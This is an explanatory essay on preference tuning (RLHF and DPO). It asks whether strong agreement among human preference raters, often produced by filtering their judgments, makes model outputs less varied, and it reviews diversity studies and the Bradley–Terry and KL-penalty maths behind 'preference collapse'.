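# Can too much agreement among preference raters narrow what an AI model can do?

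## What do preference raters do, and what would too much agreement mean?

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model. By then, the model has learned to predict text by training on an enormous body of writing, and it has usually had some practice in following instructions. Preference tuning changes which of its possible answers the model tends to give. People called preference raters compare two or more answers to the same request and pick the one they think is better, and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like the ones they chose. The best-known version of this method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Developers have since added other kinds of training, but RLHF still strongly influences the tone and manner of chatbots, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning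 from Human Feedback* (2026).

Developers usually take agreement among raters as a good sign, but it may also have a drawback. If everyone who compares answers likes the same kind, a model trained on their choices may come to give mostly that kind, and perhaps lose the ability to give any other. This worry combines three claims that each need their own evidence: that tuned models give less varied answers, that agreement among raters causes this, and that the models lose abilities in the process. The training algorithm could make answers uniform even if raters disagreed about every pair. And a model that gives one answer by default might still give many others to a user who asks for them.

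### From the rater's screen to the tuned model

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), a paper from OpenAI, describes the whole process in unusual detail. The task was to summarize posts from the discussion site Reddit. In one post, a twenty-year-old asks for tips before a first ever date, which involves cycling to the beach. One model's summary says that the writer has a date with someone they met a few days ago and is asking what to bring. Another model's summary says that it is a first date, that it involves cycling and that the writer is nervous.

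Suppose a rater is given these two summaries. The rater first writes down what each one seems to mean without looking at the post, because reading the post first would hide any ambiguity. Then the rater reads the post and marks on a nine-point scale how confident they are that one summary is better than the other. The instructions gave more weight to capturing the essence of the post than to brevity or style, but gave no firm rules for trading one against another. The rater only judges which summary is better and, as Lambert points out, both may be wrong.

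Researchers then use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second language model that gives each answer a single score. Training adjusts the model so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer raters chose. If two summaries get the same score, the model predicts that raters are equally likely to choose either one. If one summary leads by one point, the model predicts that raters will choose it about 73% of the time, and a two-point lead raises that to about 88%. Stiennon's team released nearly 65,000 comparisons, and a reward model trained on that many can score summaries that no person has read.

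In the last step the language model writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Left alone, this would push the model towards strange text that happens to score well. So the developers keep a copy of the model as it stood before tuning, the reference model, and subtract a penalty for moving away from it:

reward = score − β × log(probability under the tuned model ÷ probability under the reference model)

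The penalty strength β sets how much reward the tuned model loses for moving away from the reference model. Stiennon and colleagues mostly used 0.05. At that setting, a summary that the tuned model produces a hundred times as often as the reference model loses 0.23 points. That is about the lead of a summary that raters would prefer 56% of the time, so a weak but steady preference can outweigh the penalty for a large shift. Small changes in β matter too. With the same reward model, halving β from 0.10 to 0.05 raised the average of the logarithm in the formula, taken over the tuned model's own summaries, from 3.8 to 19.0. The team gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model's output near the kind of text the reward model was trained on, and it discourages the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, which has been a concern since the method was first used on language models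 of this size.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model, making each chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. It still measures every change against the reference model, and Lambert describes it as another way of solving the same optimisation problem.

Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while a judgment from an AI model costs less than a cent. Many teams therefore use AI models for some or all of their rating. The leading laboratories still treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage, and nobody outside them knows what share of their ratings comes from people.

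### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two raters make the same choice. Its weakness is that people who paid no attention would also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs of answers and agree on 80. If each picks answer A half the time, they would agree on 50 pairs by chance, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.6. If each picks A 90% of the time, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, and the same 80 agreements give a kappa of about −0.11. In this second case, both raters chose A on 80 pairs, and each chose B on a different ten. They never agreed on B, and because both usually pick A, chance alone would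 produce about as many agreements on A.

For *PairPref* (2026), a test of how chatbots use what they remember about a user, two people checked whether 200 pairs of test items met the test's requirements. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but kappa was exactly 0. An agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how lopsided the choices were.

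Two common variants are weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. Weighted kappa suits scales because it counts a disagreement between "much better" and "much worse" as more serious than a difference of one step. Krippendorff's alpha serves a similar purpose for larger groups of raters in which not everyone judges every item.

### How much raters agree before anyone tidies the data

In the OpenAI summarisation data, two raters who saw the same pair chose the same summary about 72% of the time. If they picked the left and right summaries equally often, that is a kappa of 0.44. The researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest pairs, where both summaries came from the same tuned model. They agreed on about 80% of the easiest pairs, where one summary was written by a person and the other by a model without preference tuning. They agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had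 discussed with each other.

Later figures are both higher and lower than these. *TaP* (2025), which presents a method for producing preference data automatically, reports nearly 80% agreement among its human raters and gives 60% to 75% as the usual range elsewhere. AI models doing the same job agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who compared arguments for persuasiveness agreed on 56% of pairs, with an alpha of 0.118, not far above chance. Larger panels are rarely unanimous. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five gave the same label about a quarter of the time.

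Some of this disagreement arises because individual raters are inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. They made the same choice 74% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but the result makes it hard to believe that two different people would naturally agree on nine pairs out of ten.

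### How datasets come to show strong agreement

Yet published datasets do report agreement of about that strength. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) gave the figure for each stage of preparing *HelpSteer2-Preference*, an open dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia. Three to five raters judged each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Weighted kappa on the raw judgments was 0.489. The team then kept only the three judgments closest together for each pair, and dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart. That removed a tenth of the pairs, and kappa rose to 0.843. Finally, the team dropped the pairs whose average rounded to zero, 22% of what remained, and kappa reached 0.878.

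Suppose four raters score a pair of answers −3, 1, 2 and 2. The rule deletes the −3, averages the rest and rounds to 2. The pair goes into training as a clear win for the second answer, and the label doesn't show that one of the four raters thought the first answer was much better. Part of the rise in kappa also comes from the rule itself, because the three closest scores out of four or five will resemble one another even if the raters chose at random.

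The successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), followed the same rules on a larger scale, with 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. The paper reports a weighted kappa of 0.890 and attributes it to strict recruitment, the removal of raters who performed poorly, and the filtering of outlying judgments and disputed pairs. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found much lower agreement in the unfiltered individual judgments behind two datasets, with a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for preferences derived from HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores. Strong consensus in a preference dataset is therefore often the result of selecting raters and judgments.

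### Why teams want agreement, and an old objection

There are good reasons to seek agreement among raters. If two people reach opposite verdicts from the same instructions, the instructions may have been unclear, or one of them may not have been reading carefully. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, concluded from early trials that agreement was crucial for training, because noisy scores can make it harder for a model to learn what earns a high score. Some of their remedies were mundane, such as clarifying whether a coherence score should take earlier turns of the conversation into account, and how to rate the helpfulness of an answer to a request that makes no sense.

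They settled such questions with the firm that supplied the raters, added human reviews, kept the three closest judgments and removed raters who consistently disagreed with the others. Weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706, and dropping the samples still in dispute raised it to 0.791. The firm and the researchers had by then thrown out about half of the judgments. The final figure reflects both clearer instructions, which are unobjectionable, and the removal of dissent, and there is no way to tell how much each contributed. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out the raters with poorer agreement did not make their reward model more accurate.

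Researchers objected to treating disagreement among raters as mere noise before chatbots arrived. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) studied how people label medical sentences to train software to extract facts. They asked a crowd which relation each sentence expressed between two terms. For a sentence calling antibiotics the first treatment for typhus, everyone chose "treats". Readers split over another sentence, which said that people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were short during the Second World War. That sentence implies that antibiotics treat typhus, since otherwise the shortage would not matter, but it does not quite state it. The disagreement showed that the sentence expressed the relation less clearly, which is useful to know when choosing training examples.

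They also found that more detailed guidelines removed disagreement without improving quality, because the rules pushed people into answers they did not believe. In their example, an official rule says that geographical relations are static, so a sentence about Monica Lewinsky getting away from Washington counts as evidence that she is located there.

Aroyo and Welty did not think all disagreement was informative. They labelled a worker low-quality if that worker kept differing from the crowd and did not generally agree with anyone else. Their evidence also comes from a task where answers can be right or wrong. The objection looks stronger, if anything, for preferences. Someone who likes short answers and someone who likes long ones do not disagree about any fact, and Zhang and colleagues traced most disputes between raters to taste or unclear requests rather than mistakes.

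Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, distinguish errors, such as a misread instruction or a misclick, from legitimate variation between people. They criticize preference datasets for combining the two into "artificial consensus", and want developers to preserve variation for its own sake. Their argument is about whose values should count, so it would hold even if majority labels did not narrow what a model can do. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, reviewed 346 papers on how people label data and suspect that workers who fear losing pay may give the answer they think the client wants. If so, some of the agreement in these datasets does not reflect the workers' own judgments.

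### Four things called consensus

The same high figure can come about in several ways, and they would not all do the same thing to a model.

Raters may agree because the pair is easy to judge. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, took two comparisons from the OpenAI data. In one, all 22 raters preferred the same summary, while in the other, 22 raters split evenly between two reasonable summaries of a post about a road trip. They attribute the difference to the gap in quality between the two candidates. Agreement of this kind depends more on the answers than on the raters. A dataset full of easy pairs may teach a model little beyond avoiding obviously bad writing, and that alone seems unlikely to make good answers more alike.

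Raters may also agree because they are alike. People with the same schooling and language may share preferences that others do not have, and comparing them with a different pool of raters would show this. Training and selection can also make raters more alike. Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters on a shared set of examples, told them which summary the researchers had chosen and why, and kept the ones who agreed with the researchers often enough. This procedure deliberately reduced any variety among the recruits.

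Raters may also appear to agree because the developer removed their disagreements afterwards, either with filters like those in the HelpSteer datasets or by majority vote. Voting is harder to notice, because if five raters split three to two and the developer records only the majority's choice, the label is identical to one from a unanimous panel.

Finally, nearly everybody may share the taste. One candidate is typicality bias, a tendency to prefer familiar-sounding text when two answers are equally good. Recruiting more varied raters would do little about a preference that people have in common, and the usual agreement statistics can miss it. If every rater picks the more familiar of two equally good answers 55% of the time, and they otherwise choose independently, two of them will agree on 50.5% of pairs. With the answers in random order, kappa is 0.01, which means almost no agreement beyond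 chance. A reward model will still learn the shared preference if it has enough comparisons, so a dataset with very low agreement can contain the sort of consensus that might make a model's answers more alike.

An agreement figure is therefore weak evidence about how varied the raters were. HelpSteer2's roughly 1,000 raters all lived in the United States. HelpSteer3's raters came from all over the world, but their agreement, measured by weighted kappa after filtering, was slightly higher than that of HelpSteer2's raters.

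### Three kinds of narrowing

"Narrower" is also ambiguous. It may refer to output diversity, which is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ. Tuning is meant to remove some of this diversity. Lambert gives the example of a large untuned model that receives the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in gambling law, the rights of plant breeders and the calendar for 2009. A tuned model names Bush, gives the dates of his presidency and stops. A loss of output diversity matters when somebody could have used the missing answers, such as a second or third plot for a short story.

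Viewpoint coverage is the share of people's values and opinions that appears in a model's answers. It can shrink while output diversity stays high, since a model might produce a hundred differently worded arguments for the same policy. Coverage can also be broad when output diversity is low, if the model gives almost the same reply every time but that reply is a fair survey of what various people think.

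Capability breadth is the range of tasks and solution methods that a model can carry out when someone samples it repeatedly or prompts it well. Losing it is the most serious of the three losses and the hardest to establish. Lambert describes much of the training that follows text prediction as drawing out abilities the model already has. On that view, tuning could change a model's habits a great deal without changing its abilities. But Lambert thinks the description fits light tuning better than the heavy training that leading models now receive. A model that solves every geometry problem with coordinates may have lost the ability to write a classical proof, or may just never offer one. Its default answer looks the same either way, so finding out requires drawing many answers from the model or asking for a classical proof outright.

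## Do models give less varied answers after preference tuning?

A drop in output diversity is the easiest of these losses to measure. A researcher gives a model the same prompt many times, with some randomness in how it chooses each word, and scores how much the answers differ. To find out what preference tuning changed, the researcher has to test both the reference model and the tuned model. Many of the best-known studies test only finished chatbots. They can show that chatbots give repetitive answers, but not that tuning caused the repetition, because a model may have given mostly one answer before it was tuned.

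### The first before-and-after comparisons

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model, small by today's standards, to summarize Reddit posts by imitating existing summaries, a step called supervised fine-tuning. This produced the reference model. They then applied RLHF, using the comparisons that Stiennon's team had collected and a penalty strength of 0.05. Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts.

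Three scores measured the variety in each set of 16 summaries. The simplest counts distinct words and short phrases, with a correction for length. The second uses a model that classifies whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and it rises when the summaries contradict each other more and imply each other less. The third uses embeddings, as do many later studies.

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts about similar things get similar lists. If we think of two lists, a and b, as arrows, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

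similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

a · b is found by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results, and |a| is the length of the arrow. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is 24 ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), it is 0. Sixteen summaries make 120 pairs, and the diversity score is 1 minus the average similarity of those pairs.

After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and embeddings, though the logical measure showed no meaningful difference. Kirk and colleagues found that summaries of different posts had also become more alike, but by a smaller amount, which suggests that the tuned model had learned a style that it used whatever the post was about. Tests on an older family of models, in several sizes, showed the same pattern.

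Some of the details don't fit a simple explanation based on raters' preferences. The researchers also had the reference model write 16 summaries of each post and used the reward model to pick the best. Across different posts, the chosen summaries were at least as varied in wording and embeddings as the reference model's own. So the raters' preferences alone, as the reward model had learned them, did not produce the house style. A heavier penalty for moving away from the reference model should have preserved variety, but both quality and variety fell.

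The result is also narrower than its reputation suggests. In first experiments on models that follow general instructions, the team found no meaningful difference in diversity. They suspected that their measures, which suit texts of about a sentence, did not work well on long answers. A model can also evidently give less varied answers and still cope better with unfamiliar kinds of input. With GPT-4 as the judge, RLHF beat supervised fine-tuning on news articles, after training on Reddit posts, and on instructions with several steps, where its advantage was largest.

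*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) approaches the question from psychology, where some researchers hope to replace human participants with language models. That would work only if a model could reproduce the differences between people. In one of the human experiments the paper draws on, participants chose the colour they associated with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation", then did so again later. A person's two choices tended to be closer together than the choices of two different people. This means that people have different associations, rather than all guessing from the same range.

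The researchers looked for the same gap in 150 simulated participants per model. They created these participants by making the model's word choices more random or by giving it invented biographies. They also asked questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin, and estimated the probability that a group held more than one concept of the same thing. For people, that probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for American politicians. No model was as diverse as people, and the preference-tuned models were generally less diverse than the models they were paired with.

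There were five such pairs, and they are a poor test of the effect of human raters. In four, the tuned model had learned from the preferences of AI models. The fifth compared the chat version of Llama 2, which had learned from human preferences, with the raw text-predicting model, so supervised fine-tuning could account for some of the loss. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* followed a series of models through each training step. Supervised fine-tuning and reward-based tuning affected the variety of finished answers differently from the spread of probabilities over the next word. Researchers who skip a step in the comparison can therefore attribute a loss of variety to the wrong step.

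### The "Artificial Hivemind"

The most debated measurements are of finished chatbots. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gathered about 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations, selected 100, and had 25 models answer each one 50 times. For every model and request, they computed the average similarity between the embeddings of the 50 answers. It was above 0.8 in 79% of cases and above 0.9 in 44%. Answers to unrelated requests had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2.

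Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the phrase "with bold, eye-catching" when asked to describe a range of slim iPhone cases with bold designs. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river, and a second, smaller cluster of answers compared it to a weaver.

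In the same paper, Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human ratings (18,750 scores for single answers and 12,500 comparisons between two answers), with 25 ratings for each item. The raters often disagreed about which answer was better. The researchers then tested how well reward models and AI judges predicted the average human rating. The predictions were less accurate than usual for answers that people thought were about equally good, and also where raters disagreed.

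Their explanation is that reward models learn mostly from pairs with a clear winner. If two answers are equally popular and the reward model still scores one higher, tuning will favour that one. This is plausible, but they did not tune a model to test it. Some of the drop is also expected even for a good reward model. When answers hardly differ in quality, small scoring errors are enough to scramble their order, which lowers the correlation with people's judgments.

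### A stricter baseline

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected to the baseline. Any two sensible answers to the same request share a subject, a language and usually a rough length, so they are more alike than an advertisement and an essay about oxygen. A better baseline would be two answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as one that describes time as a river and one that describes it as a thief.

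They built that baseline from answers the original team had shared with them. To find pairs of answers with different ideas, they used two methods. One grouped answers by their embeddings, and the other had an AI model label each answer's main idea. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, depending on the method. A score of 0.8 is therefore much less remarkable than a comparison with a baseline of 0.1 or 0.2 suggests.

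But the effect remained under the stricter baseline. In the original paper, pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues found a river in 90.2% of the 2,150 answers about time they had from the original study, and in 80.5% of 750 new answers they collected from 15 models. Weaving, the supposed second cluster, appeared in only 3.3% of the older answers, so those answers are better described as one very common metaphor and many rare ones than as two clusters.

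Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve subjects they tried, so it is a poor guide to the rest. Nobody knows how varied people's answers would be. The original study collected human ratings of answers but no human-written answers, and people have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus. Schaeffer's team tried to collect human answers to three prompts, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

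The evidence about different models has a similar problem. For each request, Jiang and colleagues picked out the 50 answers that were most alike, which came from about eight models on average. If every model gave its own distinct kind of answer, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that the figure would be about 22 if the models were impossible to tell apart. Eight is between the two, but it is hard to conclude more without knowing the figure for a varied group of writers.

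Jiang and colleagues did not determine what caused the repetition. The possibilities they list include the original training text, preference tuning, memorisation and contamination. Neither their study nor the reanalysis includes the same models before tuning, so the results don't show which of these is responsible.

In the reanalysis, telling models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the AI reader could classify. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and the AI reader could classify fewer answers.

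### What embeddings miss

Even with a good baseline, an embedding is a crude summary because it reduces a whole answer to one list of numbers, which mainly reflects the subject. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, give an example of two answers with an embedding similarity of 0.85. Readers rated the pair's similarity 2 out of 5 overall, 3 for meaning and 1 for form, since the answers differed in length, layout and some of their content.

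Eight people judged 90 pairs of answers, with three judgments per pair. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.42 with how similar people found the answers' meaning. The correlation was 0.61 when the same embedding model compared the answers sentence by sentence. For form, the ordinary embedding score had a correlation of only 0.14, which could easily be chance. People noticed an answer's length and its use of lists and headings, but the embeddings reflected very little of this.

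Qiu and colleagues then applied 25 measures to 18 models. To put different measures on one scale, they asked how the distance between two models compares with the distance between two answers from a single model:

N = (distance between random answers − distance between models) ÷ (distance between random answers − distance within a model)

An N of 1 means that two models' answers to the same request differ no more than each model's own answers do. An N of 0 means that they differ as much as two answers picked at random. Measured by embeddings, the average distance was 0.895 between random answers, 0.176 between different models' answers to the same request, and 0.101 between one model's answers to the same request, which gives an N of 0.905. N was 0.341 for a measure of shared phrases and 0.101 for the way answers end. The models were discussing the same things in different words, and each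 had its own way of ending an answer.

Whether models have become less varied over time also depends on the measure. The team compared 15 models from five families, one from each family for each year from 2024 to 2026. The distance between answers from the same model changed significantly on 22 of the 25 measures, and on 17 of those the answers became more alike. The distance between answers from different models changed significantly on 21 measures, but on 14 of those the answers became less alike. A researcher using only embeddings would have concluded that the models were converging, because the average embedding distance between them fell by 10%, but the sentence-by-sentence distance rose by 9.6%.

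These trends cannot isolate the effect of tuning, because the models also changed in size and design from year to year. To isolate it, the same study includes a smaller comparison of saved versions of two open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, from successive stages of training. The embedding distance between the two models fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after DPO, and then only to 0.164 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The models also became more alike on the sentence and phrase measures, but by the end they differed more in some matters of form, such as headings and stock openings.

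This is good evidence that preference tuning can make two models' answers more similar. It is weaker evidence about models in general, since the Allen Institute for AI developed both and may have used similar data for them. The distances also compare the models with each other, so they do not measure how repetitive either model's own answers became.

### Twenty-seven systems and a web search

Another comparison uses web search as the baseline. In September 2026, ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Give You a Smaller Slice of Knowledge Than Google* reported that even the most varied of 27 AI systems was nearly 19% less varied than a web search. The underlying study, *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), gave each model 200 differently worded prompts on each of 155 topics, broke the answers into about 70 million individual claims and grouped the claims that meant the same thing.

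Counting the groups would give a claim that appeared once the same weight as one that appeared a thousand times. The team instead used a measure from ecology, which biologists apply to species:

effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is each group's share of all the claims. If ten groups are equally common, the effective number is 10. If one of eleven groups has 90% of the claims and the other ten have 1% each, it is about 1.7. Schaeffer and colleagues used the same formula for metaphors about time and got 1.86 for answers that committed to a single metaphor.

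ScholarPeer gives scores of 2,621 for the best system and 3,110 for the web search, which puts the best system about 16% lower. The 40 web pages were written by many authors, so a single well-read person might also score lower than the search. Still, a reader who replaces searching with a chatbot loses some variety, and Wright and colleagues think their method understates how varied the search results were.

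Wright's team also found that diversity had increased over three years in every family of models except Qwen. Qiu and colleagues found growing repetition, but both teams may be right because they tested different things. Wright's team pooled the answers to many different prompts about a topic, while Qiu's team repeated the same request. A newer model might give nearly the same answer every time to one wording and still vary its answers more than older models do when the wording changes.

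The gap between chatbots and search is weak evidence about preference tuning, because the study did not compare models before and after tuning. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) found that leading models often reduce a large set of valid answers to a few standard ones, but it did not make that comparison either.

### Counting only the usable answers

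A model can score well on diversity by producing nonsense. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore counted only answers of adequate quality, and compared related models at different stages of training. They judged tuning much more favourably.

Their main test was programming. Each of 108 tasks described the input that a program would receive but left open what it should do with it, and each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input. Two valid programs counted as the same if they gave identical outputs on all the tests, however different the code looked. This avoids embeddings altogether, and there is no need for an AI judge. In its simplest form the score is:

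effective diversity = number of different valid programs ÷ number of programs written

Suppose an untuned model writes 32 programs, of which 10 work and 9 of those are distinct. A tuned model also writes 32, of which 25 work and 15 of those are distinct. If the score is the number of distinct working programs divided by the total written, the tuned model scores higher (15/32 against 9/32), even though far more of its working programs are duplicates (10 of 25 against 1 of 10).

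In the experiment, the preference-tuned models' programs were much less varied, as measured by embeddings, than those of models that had only had supervised fine-tuning. They were more varied as measured by effective diversity, because more of them worked. Among working programs alone, the tuned models produced more repetition.

Preferences account for less of the advantage in programming than the headline result suggests. DPO alone gave a small gain over supervised fine-tuning that could have been chance. The clear gain came from models trained with reinforcement learning. These were all Tülu 3 models in that comparison, and their last training stage rewards verifiably correct answers, so they would be expected to write more programs that run.

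For stories, DPO alone did bring a clear gain, but the measure is more debatable. An AI model scored the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair, both from 0 to 1. The researchers then multiplied the two quality scores by 1 minus the similarity. Two stories with quality 0.9 and similarity 0.6 get 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4, or about 0.32, while two with quality 0.6 and similarity 0.3 get about 0.25. Because the formula includes both quality scores, a pair of better stories can score higher even if they are much more alike. The AI judge may also favor the same kinds of stories that tuning trained the models to write.

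The right measure depends on what the answers are for. The tuned models were better for someone who needs ten usable programs, since varied failures are of no use to that person. For the question of rater agreement, duplicates among the working programs matter more. Raters should agree that broken code is bad, and the concern is that their agreement may also reduce the variety of code that works.

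The clearest test of tuning on human comparisons is still the one by Kirk and colleagues, which used short summaries and a small model. The raters who supplied its preference data agreed on only about 72% of pairs, so the summaries became more alike even though the feedback was far from unanimous. The experiment did not compare groups of raters with different levels of agreement, so it could not show whether agreement affected how varied the summaries were.

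## How can agreement among raters turn into sameness of output?

The equations behind preference tuning give the effect that agreement among raters should have on a model's answers if training works perfectly. The split among raters sets the gap between two answers' scores. That gap and the penalty strength β then set how often the tuned model gives each answer.

### From a split among raters to a share of answers

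Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by comparing them two at a time. In the Bradley–Terry model, each answer y has a score r(y), and the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the gap between their scores:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Solving the formula for the gap gives the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers A. If 60% of raters prefer A, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the gap is 0.41. If 95% prefer A, the odds are 95 to 5, or 19, and the gap is 2.94.

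The same gap between the scores of A and B can come from two very different groups of raters, and the scores don't show which. In one group, 60% of people always prefer A and the other 40% always prefer B. In the other, everybody is nearly indifferent and picks A six times out of ten.

The second step is the tuning itself. The developer wants the model with the highest average score after subtracting the penalty. In that ideal model, score minus penalty has to come out the same for every answer, because otherwise moving a little probability to the answer with more would raise the average. Solving for the probabilities gives:

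p*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z

p₀(y) is the probability that the reference model gives answer y, and p*(y) is the probability that the ideal tuned model gives it. Z is the sum of p₀(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β) over all possible answers to the prompt, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, calls the result a "reward-tilted reference". A large β hardly tilts it at all, and a small β piles the probability onto the answers with the highest scores.

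Suppose A and B are the only two answers and the reference model gives each of them half the time. Dividing the formula for A by the formula for B removes Z and p₀, leaving the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. At β = 1, the model's split matches the raters', so a 60/40 split gives 60% A. At β = 0.5, the odds of 1.5 become 1.5², or 2.25, and A's share rises to 69%. At β = 0.1, they become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the model gives A 98% of the time.

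| Raters who prefer A | A's share at β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 69% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | 99.97% |
| 95% | 95% | 99.7% | practically 100% | practically 100% |

Two randomly chosen raters would agree on 52% of pairs with a 60/40 split and on 90.5% of pairs with a 95/5 split. At β = 1, B makes up 40% of the answers in the first case and 5% in the second. At β = 0.05, the setting that Stiennon's team mostly used, B practically disappears in both. Agreement speeds up the loss of variety, but under strong optimisation even a slim majority is enough to cause it. Researchers call the end state mode collapse, in which the model gives nearly all its probability to one answer or one kind of answer.

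Real raters agree by much more than a slim majority. In the OpenAI summarisation data, they agreed 72% of the time. If all the pairs had been equally hard, that would mean a split of about 83 to 17, and at β = 0.1 the model would produce the less popular summary less than once in a million tries.

Having more answers to choose from doesn't do much to keep the output varied. If there are ten equally likely mottoes, and one beats each of the others by 60 to 40 while the other nine tie, the favourite's share of the output rises from 10% to 14% at β = 1. At β = 0.1, it rises to about 87%.

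### When every rater agrees

Reward-model training minimises a loss, which for each comparison is:

loss = −ln(chance that the reward model gave to the rater's choice)

If every rater picks A, the loss is 0.127 at a score gap of 2, 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10. It keeps falling as the gap grows, so training has no best gap to settle on. With a 60/40 split, the average loss is lowest at a gap of 0.41 and has tripled by a gap of 5, because each vote for B then adds a large loss. The dissenting votes therefore keep the gap from growing indefinitely. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that ideal data and ideal training would recover the raters' true scores, and with them the split. But no finite gap corresponds to a split of 100 to 0.

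In practice the gap stays finite because the reward model scores every pair with the same parameters and researchers usually stop its training early. The final gap for a unanimous pair therefore depends partly on when they stopped, which is unrelated to how much better the preferred answer was.

An inflated gap has the same effect as a weak penalty, because the score and β appear in the formula for the tuned model only as the score divided by β. If someone deletes the dissenting 40% from the earlier example and the gap grows from 0.41 to 5 before training stops, A's share rises from 60% to 99.3% even at β = 1. A pair that only one person judged is automatically unanimous, so the reward model can learn about the missing dissent only from how raters judged similar pairs.

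The same problem affects DPO. If raters always choose the same answer from a pair, training can keep pushing the rejected answer's probability towards zero, whatever the value of β.

### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues focused mostly on what goes wrong when the reward model is perfect. If 51% of people prefer one answer and there is no penalty, giving that answer every time earns the highest average reward. With a penalty of β = 0.1, they calculate that an answer that more than 70% of raters prefer gets over 99% of the output. By the same formula, 62% is enough to exceed 99%. They use the term "preference collapse" for cases where the minority's choice almost disappears.

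They also found that the reference model can distort the output. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A, but the reference model gives B nine times as often as A. At β = 1, the tuned model should, in their view, give A 60% of the time. The formula makes it give A only 14% of the time, because the penalty keeps it close to the reference model. So a small β exaggerates the majority's preference, but raising it can preserve a bias from the reference model that no rater had.

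To measure how unevenly reference models assign probability, the team had Llama-2-7B write two answers to each prompt and compared their probabilities. One answer was usually far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were spread much more evenly. The team suspects that length is responsible. A text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so the longer of two answers is usually much less probable. This makes the finding less alarming, because a model can still express a minority view often if it has thousands of ways of wording it, even though each long wording is improbable.

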